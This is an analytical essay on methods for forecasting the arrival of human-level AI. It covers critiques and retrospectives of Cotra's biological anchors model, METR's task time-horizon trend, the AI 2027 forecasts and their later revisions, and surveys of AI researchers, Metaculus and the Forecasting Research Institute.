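Eliezer Yudkowsky criticized the method in 2021, in an imagined dialogue that begins with an older forecast of the same kind. In 1988 Hans Moravec used what was known about the retina to estimate that the brain performs about 10¹³ operations a second. He expected supercomputers to reach that speed by about 2010 and human-level AI to arrive around the same time. Supercomputers reached it in 2008, but human-level AI did not arrive then.

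Yudkowsky argues that the date depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge. Moravec had a good graph of available computing power, but almost no information about how much would be needed at each level of knowledge. The brain's speed shows how much computing power one design uses, and another design may need much less. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, so a brain has to do a great deal in parallel. A chip can perform a billion steps a second, one after another, and may therefore finish some tasks with fewer operations.

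Yudkowsky still expected AGI to come eventually, and objected only to deriving its date from the brain's statistics.

This objection is sound, and Moravec's forecast is a real example of the problem. Cotra partly anticipated it by spreading her probabilities over many powers of ten and by using data about how artificial networks learn. But all her estimates are of the computing power that the methods of 2020 might need. The model includes progress in knowledge only as a steady improvement in efficiency, so it can't properly represent a new method that abruptly changes the requirement.

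### Can theory set a bound?

Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, defends a more modest use of the report in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He agrees that the model omits important factors and that people will almost certainly not build transformative AI by one enormous run of trial and error, but he thinks the model is still useful for judging which probabilities are reasonable. For instance, he takes the model as evidence that by 2060 developers will be "swimming in compute" and will have had forty years to solve their other problems. He would therefore be mildly surprised if transformative AI had not arrived by then.

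| Arrival by | Karnofsky's estimate | Range he finds defensible |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | At least 10% | 10 to 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25 to 75% |
| 2100 | About two-thirds | One-third to 90% |

These are bounds on what someone may reasonably believe. An earliest or latest possible date would require much more.

To establish an earliest possible date, someone would have to show that every possible design needs at least a certain amount of computation, and that nobody could obtain that amount before a certain year. Studying the brain cannot establish the first condition. If 10¹⁵ operations a second are enough for a brain, then some physical system can work at that speed, but another might need only a thousandth as much. Complexity theorists cannot yet prove useful minimums even for much simpler tasks. Cotra's argument from AlphaStar gives a kind of minimum, but only for methods that companies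 knew about and had tried.

Setting a latest date for human-level AI requires an upper limit on the computation needed, and the evolution anchor may be too low to provide one. Shulman and Bostrom pointed out that we would observe our own existence however lucky it was, so rerunning evolution might not produce intelligence again. The anchor also counts only the computation done by nervous systems and leaves out what it would take to simulate the animals' environment. Cotra herself left a 10 per cent chance that even this much computation would be too little.

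A true maximum would not be enough either, because by the date in question someone would also have to know how to use that much computation and be able and willing to pay for it.

### The 2026 retrospectives

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors*, published on Astral Codex Ten in February 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander compared the model's inputs with what had happened in the six years since the report. He found that Cotra's projections for spending and the price of computation were close, and that she was right to expect progress to come from larger training runs. Her largest error was underestimating algorithmic progress. She assumed that algorithms would become about 30 per cent more efficient each year, but by the estimates he uses the figure was about 200 per cent, a tripling every year. Over five years the difference compounds to a factor of about 65.

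The error arose from limited data. Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of the model. She relied mainly on a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who measured how much computation networks needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition program from 2012. By 2019 the best network needed 44 times less, a halving roughly every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers could not optimise directly for something nobody had built. Alexander explains that AlexNet's task was already easy, and that efficiency improves faster on harder tasks. Even if Cotra had used the paper's rate, she would have estimated efficiency gains of only about 68 per cent a year.

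Alexander estimates that effective compute grew 10.7 times a year, a figure he gets by multiplying 3.6 for more computation by 3.0 for better algorithms. He says Cotra had expected 3.6 times in total, but the rates in Epoch AI's summary imply only about 2.5 from 2025 onwards. Either way, her model underestimated annual growth by a factor of three or four. It also didn't account for companies training their models for longer.

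He concludes that correcting the growth rates, or even just the one for algorithms, would have brought the forecast close to the dates people now expect. His evidence is John Crox's recalculation of a related model by Tom Davidson, which moved that model's date from around 2040 to 2030. But faster growth alone moved the date only to late 2034. The rest of the change came from lowering the requirement, based on a judgment that the AI systems of 2024 could already automate a few per cent of AI research. Recent data corrected the growth rates, but the requirement is still largely a matter of opinion.

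Alexander also defends the anchors on the grounds that the very high and very low ones cancel out, and that keeping only the medium-horizon anchor hardly changes the median. *Contra Alexander's half-defence of bio anchors*, a reply from the same year, objects that averaging helps only if each estimate has some connection to reality. Someone who multiplies five numbers, each wrong by about a factor of two, will typically be wrong by less than a factor of five. But the reply's own attempt to estimate the number of car dealerships in the United States this way was wrong by a factor of ten, and Cotra's horizon alone spans a factor of a billion. The reply especially criticizes the evolution anchor because it is dominated by nematodes, whose nervous systems have no obvious bearing on how hard human intelligence is to build.

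The cancellation protects the median but not the bounds that Karnofsky wanted from the model, because the chance of a very early or very late arrival depends mostly on the extreme anchors, which have the weakest support.

The lifetime anchor already looks too low. By 2025 the largest training runs used more than 10²⁶ operations. If algorithms tripled in efficiency each year after 2020, such a run was equivalent to over 2 × 10²⁸ operations at 2020 efficiency. That is twice the anchor's median, yet the world economy is not growing by 30 per cent a year.

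Alexander thinks that short horizons are ruled out too, because AI systems can already do tasks that take people hours. He seems to confuse the time a task takes a person with Cotra's horizon, which is how long it takes during training to find out whether a change helped. If a model that learned mostly by predicting the next word can do work that takes a person an hour, training with short horizons may achieve more than she expected.

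The two essays also disagree about test-time compute, which means letting an AI model calculate for longer before it answers. Developers began to use it heavily around 2024, and it improved AI faster than larger training runs alone would have. The reply to Alexander treats this as the kind of change Yudkowsky had warned about. Alexander considers it too small to undermine a forecasting model that spans so many powers of ten. A commenter on the reply agrees with him, noting that long calculations soon cost more than hiring a person.

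Motivated thinking is another possible source of error. In the discussion on Astral Codex Ten, one reader suggested that Cotra might have adjusted some other input if a correct rate for algorithms had produced a startlingly early date. The reader considered this a bias that affects most people, not dishonesty. Someone pointed out in reply that only one suitable study of algorithms existed, so she had little freedom to choose that input. The reader answered that her 2022 update changed about five other things, all of which made the date earlier. Nobody can settle this from the published numbers, but a model that depends on so many judgments gives its author room to reach a date that seems reasonable.

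Before most of this evidence came in, Marius Hobbhahn argued in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* that the model should use a range for each growth rate instead of Cotra's single values. He changed the inputs and got 2025 to 2040 as the most likely period. Ranges for the growth rates would have given early dates more probability, and might have shown how much the forecast depended on a number that Cotra had barely researched.

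Both 2026 essays say the report's date is wrong, but they compare it mainly with newer forecasts rather than with an actual arrival date. If transformative AI arrives in the late 2020s, that will be strong evidence against the model, which put the probability of arrival before 2030 at about 8 per cent. If it arrives in the late 2040s, Cotra's original date will have been nearly right, even though her growth rates were wrong.

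## Task-length trends and AI 2027: a date from extrapolation

Cotra had no direct measure of how close AI had come to human ability, so she estimated how much computation it might take to get the rest of the way. Another way to estimate a date is to measure what AI systems can already do and extrapolate the trend. The best-known such measure is the length of tasks AI systems can complete, which the non-profit METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research) has tracked since 2025. AI 2027, a widely read scenario published in April 2025, relied partly on METR's trend. It described AI taking over AI research and becoming superintelligent by the end of 2027.

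### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning. One of the shortest is to pick a certain type of file from a list of four, which takes a person about three seconds. A typical one-hour task is to work out from examples the rules for converting data from one format to another, then write a program that does it. One eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run thirty times faster.

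The researchers had skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, attempt most of the tasks, and averaged the times of those who succeeded. For 21 tasks they had to estimate the time themselves. They then ran each AI model about eight times on each task and fitted a curve to its results:

P(success) = σ(β × (log *h* − log *t*))

Here *t* is the time the task takes a person, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half at zero. When *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero and the model succeeds half the time, so *h* is the model's 50% time horizon. β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

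OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had a horizon of about 110 minutes. Horizons at 80 per cent success were four to six times shorter. If o3's was five times shorter, β is 0.86, and the curve puts its chance of success at 80 per cent on a 22-minute task and 20 per cent on one that takes a person about nine hours.

The horizon describes how hard a task is for people, not how long the AI works. AI systems usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A 50 per cent success rate also does not mean that the AI has an even chance of completing every task. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where METR publishes new measurements, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

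GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of two seconds. Between GPT-2 and o3, the horizon doubled about every 207 days, or seven months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. Kwa and colleagues trust this rate more than the horizon of any single model, because an unusually easy set of tasks would raise every model's score together.

### How the trend changed with the tasks

In January 2026 METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, which has 228 tasks. The new tasks changed the recent trend:

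| Models included | Doubling time, 2025 tasks | Doubling time, 2026 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 195.8 days | 196.5 days |
| Since 2023 | 165.3 days | 130.8 days |
| Since 2024 | 108.9 days | 88.6 days |

The first row hardly changed, partly because METR kept the old scores for models from before 2023. The other two rows changed mainly because the new tasks lowered the scores of older models and raised those of newer ones. The score for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57 per cent and GPT-5's rose by 55 per cent, although neither model had changed. METR considers the new set better, but the measured speed of progress evidently depends partly on which tasks the testers choose.

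On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a setting that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme shapes. The correction lowered its estimates of recent models' time horizons by up to 20 per cent, according to METR's note *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*.

The extrapolation also assumes that every doubling of task length is an equal step. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) estimates from the same 228 tasks how difficulty for AI rises with the time a task takes humans, and finds that it hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for an AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

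The best models crossed the easy stretch in 2023 and 2024, which may have made the recent trend look faster than it was, but this doesn't explain all of the speed. In the January table, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of 60 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later, had a horizon of 320 minutes. Both are beyond the easy stretch, and the increase is equivalent to doubling about every 113 days, or every 130 days if the March correction lowered the later figure by a full 20 per cent.

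The seven-month trend has already proved too slow as a forecast. Extended from o3, it gives a horizon of about seven hours in May 2026. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart that month, with a horizon of at least 16 hours and a 95 per cent interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Earlier in the year, a member of METR's staff wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that their predictions from only a month before already felt "much too conservative".

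### Why METR distrusts values above 16 hours

When METR added Mythos Preview, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. To find the length at which a model succeeds half the time, testers need tasks long enough for it to fail. Only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, so one or two lucky successes can change the result by many hours. The human times are also uncertain, because METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or longer and estimated the rest.

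METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) had already described the new set of tasks as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models could do most of them. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update METR published on 20 November, concludes that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and that some abilities continue to improve exponentially. Models did worse where the work required judgment. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

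### From 16 hours to a work-month

Kwa and colleagues extended their trend to a horizon of 167 hours, about one month of full-time work. They chose a month partly because new employees often become useful after about that long. Going from 16 hours to 167 takes log₂(167/16), or 3.4 doublings. At doubling times of 89, 131 and 196 days, that would take about 10, 15 and 22 months. An AI system would then reach the one-month horizon in March 2027, July 2027 or March 2028, counting from May 2026.

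The starting point is nearly as uncertain as the speed, so the next table repeats the calculation for both ends of the interval for Mythos Preview. The last column shows the results for 80 per cent success, assuming that the 80 per cent horizon is still a fifth of the 50 per cent horizon.

| Doubling time | From 16 hours | From 8.5 hours | From 55 hours | From 16 hours, at 80% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
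| 89 days | 10 months | 13 months | 5 months | 17 months |
| 131 days | 15 months | 18 months | 7 months | 25 months |
| 196 days | 22 months | 28 months | 10 months | 37 months |

The results range from October 2026 to mid-2029, even though every row assumes the trend continues unchanged. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues gave mid-2029 as their central estimate for the same milestone and warned that most of their uncertainty came from factors the calculation left out.

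### From long software tasks to human-level AI

Extrapolation leaves out possible changes in the trend. *METR time horizons now 10x year* argues that growth since 2024 has been fast because developers greatly expanded reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for success. It predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once this training takes up a large share of developers' computing budgets and they can no longer expand it so quickly. Automated AI research could instead speed growth up.

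METR's tasks also cover only a small part of what people do. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, but with different horizons, and expects horizons for all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. If an AI's horizon in some field is a hundred times shorter than in software, that horizon must double another 6.6 times to reach the same length. That takes 19 months at the fastest of the three rates and 43 months at the slowest.

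Even within software, the tasks are tidier than most jobs, because a computer can score them automatically and they require no knowledge of a particular company or project. When METR had people fix problems in its own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. An AI with a one-month horizon on METR's scale would match the contractor, whose month of work might take an experienced colleague between 9 and 33 hours.

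Companies have begun to publish results from real work, and these show much shorter time horizons. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often its AI agents complete real research tasks on their own. From March to October 2026, the success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. A logistic curve through the two October figures crosses 50 per cent at a little over two hours, compared with a little under one hour in March. This calculation is crude, and researchers may have given better agents harder work, but it suggests that the horizon on real research doubled about every five months, starting far below 16 hours.

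The writer Ramez Naam calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, at 80 per cent success, OpenAI's real-world horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend or AI 2027 would predict, and that the gap is widening. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026), a researcher at Epoch AI, tested six models on tasks from the organisation's daily work. None met the standard it expects of an employee.

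These results count heavily against reading METR's horizon as the length of job an AI can take over, but less against the trend itself. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks for "messiness", such as unclear feedback or a changing environment, and found that models did worse on the messier ones but improved at a similar rate. Naam's finding disagrees with theirs, which matters for dates because a constant gap delays a milestone by a fixed number of doublings, while a growing gap could delay it much longer.

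Finally, someone has to decide what horizon counts as human level. METR's researchers note that human-level AI could technically have an infinite horizon, because people can keep working on a project for as long as it takes. A month is a reasonable milestone for software, but no measurement shows it is the right one for "most or all cognitive tasks".

### How the AI 2027 authors got their date

The AI Futures Project, led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published AI 2027 with several forecasting models. One predicted when AI companies would have a "superhuman coder", which would do all the programming in AI research faster and more cheaply than the best engineers. It started from METR's 80% horizon, estimated the horizon a superhuman coder would need, and simulated many paths from one to the other. A second version of this forecast estimated when AI would master a set of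 research-engineering tests and how long it would then take to close the remaining gap between those tests and real work. Other models estimated how much faster research would go once superhuman coders existed.

In some of the simulations the horizon doubled at a constant rate. In others its growth was superexponential, with each doubling taking about 10 per cent less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes *d* months, then *n* doublings take

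*d* × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / (1 − 0.9)

However large *n* becomes, this never exceeds 10*d*. If the first doubling takes five months, the horizon becomes infinite after 50 months.

In June 2025 a physicist who blogs as titotal published a long critique of the model. One of his main targets was this curve, which he said forces an early date almost regardless of the evidence. On the superexponential curve, an AI that starts with a horizon of 15 minutes reaches 167 hours after about 31 months. An AI that starts with a horizon of one second, 900 times shorter, takes about 43 months, only a year longer. With a constant doubling time of five months, the difference would be about four years. Titotal also showed that the curve fitted the historical data poorly, and that a graph the authors had shared did not match their model.

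Eli Lifland, who worked on the model, accepted several of the corrections but defended superexponential growth. He argued that longer tasks eventually stop requiring new skills, since someone who can manage a two-year project can probably manage a four-year one. An AI that matched people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, so at some point the horizon must grow faster than any exponential. This is a good argument for the eventual shape of the curve, but it does not show that the speed-up has already begun or that 10 per cent is the right amount, and those assumptions determine the date.

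The data are inconclusive too. METR tested a hyperbolic curve, which also reaches infinity at a finite date, on models released up to March 2025, and found that a plain exponential fitted much better. Doubling times have since shortened, as they would under superexponential growth. But a single speed-up around 2024, followed by steady exponential growth at the new rate, would have produced the same pattern so far.

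The published graph for AI 2027 did not show the intended model, and it misled readers. In August 2025, tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, posted METR's figure of 25 minutes for GPT-5's 80% horizon, and another reader called it strong evidence against the superexponential model. The published line reached four hours by the end of that year. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, later found that the 80% horizon had grown at 0.66 times the pace of that line, but at 1.04 times the pace of a central path from the intended model. The reader was right that progress was behind the graph, but the graph could not show whether the model had failed.

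### Marking their own predictions

Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the whole scenario with what happened in 2025. They calculated how fast each quantity had moved relative to the prediction, where 1 means on schedule.

| AI 2027's prediction | What happened |
|---|---|
| 85% on the programming test SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue reaches $18 billion | About $20 billion |
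| Leading AI company worth $500 billion in June 2025 | OpenAI reached this in October 2025 |
| Speed-up of AI research from using AI | Behind schedule |

Overall, progress had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. They later estimated about 75 per cent from data up to July 2026. They judged most of the qualitative predictions, such as impressive but unreliable AI agents, to be on schedule.

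Few AI forecasters have published predictions precise enough to grade, and fewer have graded them. But the authors were judging their own work, and the overall figure depends on how they combined the parts. If every prediction counts equally, the average is already 75 per cent and the median 84. The largest shortfall was on the programming test in which OpenAI's audit found serious flaws, so the low scores may partly reflect bad questions. The most important predictions, about automated research and superintelligence in 2027, are not yet due.

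### Later, then earlier again

In December 2025 the authors replaced their original model with one that put full automation of coding roughly three years later than the original had. They have since moved their dates earlier again.

| When | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025, in the scenario | Full automation of coding, then superintelligence | During 2027 |
| February 2026 | Full automation of coding | 2029 (Kokotajlo's median), early 2030s (Lifland's) |
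| April 2026 | Full automation of coding | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo's median) |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 50% before 2029 (Kokotajlo) |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely during 2027 (all the authors) |

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) attributes the April change partly to METR's new tasks and partly to a judgment by Kokotajlo. Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him so much that he lowered the 80% horizon he thought necessary for full automation from three years to one. This reduces the number of doublings needed by log₂ 3, or about 1.6, without any AI system having improved.

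By August the authors had lost some confidence in the method. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) says that forecasting from time horizons has "huge weaknesses". It is unclear which horizon would correspond to automated coding, or whether any finite one does, and people disagree strongly about superexponential growth. The authors began to use other measures, including company revenue and how much AI speeds up programmers.

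The November revision followed METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which was based partly on confidential company data. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the figure was 1.9 on Anthropic's own index and that METR attributed perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI. Eighty per cent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, which gives a speed-up from AI of about 1.7 times.

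Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, arrived at the same speed-up of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the probability of a speed-up that large by November was under 4 per cent even in Kokotajlo's version of their model. Unless companies deliberately slow down, they now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, meaning AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028.

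METR's estimate, if right, is important evidence, and the authors were right to change their minds, but it is a weak basis for moving a date by a year or more. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check it. METR warned that the index measures easily verified tasks and may exaggerate real improvement, and that progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. The authors could not establish why the result differed so much from their model's prediction, and most of the simple extrapolations they used in its place gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, accepts that the evidence supports earlier dates but puts the probability of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent, and worries that some people are overreacting.

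### Beside the solar forecasts

Like the price of solar panels, METR's horizon is a measured quantity with a fairly regular exponential trend, but the solar forecasters had much more data to test their method on.

| | Solar panels in 2013 | AI time horizons in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of series | 33 yearly changes | About seven years, with the fast trend dating only from 2024 |
| Comparable cases | 53 technologies and 6,391 test forecasts | No other technology with a similar series and a known outcome |
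| Measure | Dollars per watt | Success on a set of tasks that testers have to keep replacing |
| Target | A price on a given date | Human-level AI, with no agreed horizon |

Under Farmer and Lafond's formula for independent shocks, expected forecast errors grow as the record gets shorter. For a forecast two years ahead, measured in units of the typical yearly shock, the expected squared error is 2.3 with 33 yearly changes and 3.9 with seven. With three or fewer, the formula gives no finite answer. The 89-day doubling time falls in this range because it comes from about two years of models. Quarterly figures would add data points but wouldn't lengthen the record. The formula also assumes that AI horizons behave like those cost series, which nobody has been able to test.

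Horizons in mathematics, driving or other fields cannot replace the missing cases. They come from the same few years and often from the same models, so they are likely to speed up or slow down together. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted mainly by language models and checked by people, finds the same problem across the field, which has no resolved forecasts from which to judge anyone's calibration.

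A narrower forecast, that an AI system will have a 167-hour horizon on METR's kind of software task by March 2028, has a date and a definite outcome. But checking it properly would take a lot of skilled work. Timing three people on each of ten month-long tasks would take about 5,000 hours, roughly twice as much as all the human attempts in the 2025 study combined.

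## Expert surveys and forecasting platforms: dates from judgment

Cotra and the AI 2027 team measured what they could and filled the gaps in their models with judgment. Surveys and forecasting platforms ask people for a date instead of building a model. Most of the commonly quoted figures come from three organisations. AI Impacts, a research project, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. The website Metaculus combines forecasts from anyone who wants to take part. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of AI experts and compares their forecasts with those of superforecasters, people with an exceptional record on short-range questions about world events.

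### Armstrong and Sotala's 95 predictions

Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions, made over several decades, of when human-level AI would arrive. Forecasters tended to put it 15 to 25 years ahead, whatever year they were writing. If people said "twenty years" in 1970 and again in 1990, their forecasts contained no information about progress. Sarma and colleagues caution in their RAND review of the field that the pattern comes from a limited dataset, and that most historical predictions were informal and had vague targets.

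Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions looked no different from those of non-experts, or from predictions that had already failed. Sarma and colleagues repeat this finding. But Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, later traced the comparison between experts and non-experts to a misread spreadsheet column, which recorded how each person had arrived at a prediction, not whether that person was an expert. The comparison is therefore not evidence that AI researchers know as little about the date as everyone else.

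### Four surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts surveys people who have published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. In December 2024, for its latest survey, it wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Removing replies from people invited by mistake left 1,580. The results came out in September 2026. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* gives the sizes of the earlier surveys. Each date in the table is the year by which the combined answers give a 50 per cent chance.

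| Survey | Answers analysed | Machines better at every task | Years ahead | All occupations automatable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 | About 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 or 2060, depending on the source | 37 or 38 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 |

The largest change came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when the forecast date for AI being able to do every task moved about 13 years earlier in fourteen months. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys. AI Impacts also widened its sample from two publication venues to six, but it kept the questions almost the same, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. The change was therefore probably a reaction to news.

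In these surveys, the predicted time until human-level AI fell from 45 years to 18 over eight years, rather than staying constant. But 18 years is well within Armstrong and Sotala's range of 15 to 25, so a sceptic could say that researchers have merely settled on the usual answer. Later surveys can test this. If the sceptic is right, the predicted time should stay near twenty years instead of continuing to shrink.

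The 2024 answers were also 21 months old when they appeared. Participants gave them before any AI system had won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad and before METR had published its first time horizons.

### Two questions that should have similar answers

AI Impacts randomly assigned each participant one of two questions about human-level AI. Some estimated when "high-level machine intelligence" would exist, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others estimated when all occupations would be fully automatable, meaning that for any occupation, people could build machines to do it better and more cheaply than human workers. In 2023 the forecast was 2047 for all tasks and 2116 for all occupations.

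The 69-year gap is very strange, because occupations consist of tasks. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can also do every occupation, so the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. Slow adoption cannot explain the gap, because AI Impacts told participants to consider what would be feasible, not what people would adopt.

Sarma and colleagues make the gap look more natural than it is. They write that full automation of labour requires economic deployment as well as capability. They also describe the question about tasks with wording from a different survey, in which Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked about machines that could do "most human professions" as well as a typical person. That would be much easier than doing every task.

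The blogger thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, wonders whether the respondents really imagine machines that do everything better than people, including AI research, followed by generations in which some jobs still can't be automated. He notes that the researchers who ran the survey were puzzled too. They could not fully explain the gap, which was still 56 years in the 2024 survey.

One likely cause is the order of the questions. Before estimating a date for all occupations, participants estimated dates for particular jobs, such as surgeon, and for a job they expected to be among the last automated. This would have made them think of the hardest cases, whereas "every task" is abstract enough that people can answer without picturing a specific task.

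Even the way of asking for a probability changes the date. In its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), AI Impacts gave some participants fixed years and asked for probabilities, and gave others fixed probabilities and asked for years. Someone with a settled view that human-level AI has a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2045 should say so whether she is given the year or the percentage. According to Sarma and colleagues, such differences in framing can move the date by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same.

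Critics of the surveys have focused on who answers them. Only about a tenth of the people invited in 2024 replied. Portfolio reports that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies publish less than they used to. But people who expect rapid progress may also be more likely to choose a career in AI. Grace, who has led all four surveys, argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that people underestimate the method because of misunderstandings. The critics' concern is reasonable, but the wording of the question is a bigger problem, because a larger or more representative sample would not help to decide between 2042 and 2098.

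### How thousands of answers become one year

The published dates also depend on statistical choices. Adamczewski (2024) examines these choices in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* Each participant gives three pairs of a year and a probability. Analysts must use judgment both in fitting a smooth curve to each participant's three points and in combining the curves into one.

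Suppose three researchers give human-level AI a 70, 50 and 5 per cent chance of arriving by 2040. The middle researcher's 50 per cent date is 2040. But the three probabilities average about 42 per cent, so a curve averaging the researchers' forecasts reaches 50 per cent later than 2040. An analyst who reports the middle researcher's date would therefore publish a different year from one who uses the averaged curve, even though both have the same answers.

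Curve fitting matters most for distant dates. Participants who were asked about fixed years gave probabilities only for dates within about 50 years, so for them a date such as 2116 comes from extending the fitted curve beyond the years they were asked about.

A single year also doesn't show how much people disagree. In 2023 the combined answers put the chance of machines outperforming people at every task at 10 per cent by 2027 and 50 per cent by 2047. AI Impacts reports that individual answers also differed widely, which means that few of the researchers expected human-level AI in 2047 itself.

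### Metaculus

Metaculus forecasters can change their answers at any time, so the site shows how opinion moves between surveys. Its median date for AGI was about 2070 in 2020, according to Sarma and colleagues. The median fell to around 2030 by 2025, then rose to about 2033 by early 2026. In late July 2026, the site's own list of questions showed October 2032, based on about 1,900 forecasters.

Between 2025 and early 2026, the expected wait grew from about five years to seven. That doesn't imply carelessness, because a good forecaster's estimates should be about as likely to move later as earlier. If she expects to believe in an earlier date next year, she should already believe in it now. The slide from 2070 to 2030, by contrast, needs explaining. Either developments in AI repeatedly surprised people in the same direction, or people were slow to take them in. Anyone who extrapolated the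 slide would have wrongly expected the date to keep moving earlier.

The Metaculus dates are not directly comparable with those of AI Impacts. Forecasting questions need conditions that someone can check, so the Metaculus question about the "first general AI system" includes specific feats, such as assembling a complicated model car from instructions. A separate question about "weakly general AI" has easier conditions, and in July 2026 its median date was August 2028, four years earlier than the first question's. Sarma and colleagues point out that checkable conditions narrow what is being forecast, which probably makes the dates on such platforms too early for anyone with a broader idea of AGI.

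Without such conditions, people can't even agree whether the event has happened. In October 2026 the publication Cybernews polled 103 researchers, defining AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports these answers:

| When AGI arrives | Share of researchers |
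|---|---|
| It already exists | 22.3% |
| Within two years | 24.3% |
| In three to five years | 19.4% |
| Never, because nobody can build it | 3.9% |

Two-thirds of respondents thought AGI already existed or would arrive within five years, but 52.4 per cent said that reaching it would take a fundamental breakthrough. If everyone answered both questions, at least 18 per cent must hold both views. These respondents either expect a breakthrough soon or hold the contradictory view that AGI already exists and still requires a breakthrough. The poll is small, but it is a reason not to assume that people who answer a question about AGI have worked out what their answer implies.

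### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute deals with the problem of defining AGI by making agreement part of the question. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, it asked its panel for the chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. It defined AGI strictly, as AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. It then asked when this would happen, assuming it happens before 2100.

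The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance and a conditional date of 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the same 80 per cent chance from the superforecasters, with a date of 2047.

News reports often quote only the date, which leaves out a fifth of the probability. An expert who gives both median answers believes the following:

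- There is an 80 per cent chance of AGI before 2100.
- If it comes by then, there is a 50 per cent chance that it comes by 2050.
- The overall chance by 2050 is therefore 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 per cent.

The overall chance reaches 50 per cent only when the conditional chance reaches 62.5 per cent (0.5 ÷ 0.8), which must be later than 2050. AI Impacts' dates have a different condition, that scientific activity continues without major disruption. The 2050 date and AI Impacts' 2042 are therefore answers to questions with different definitions and assumptions.

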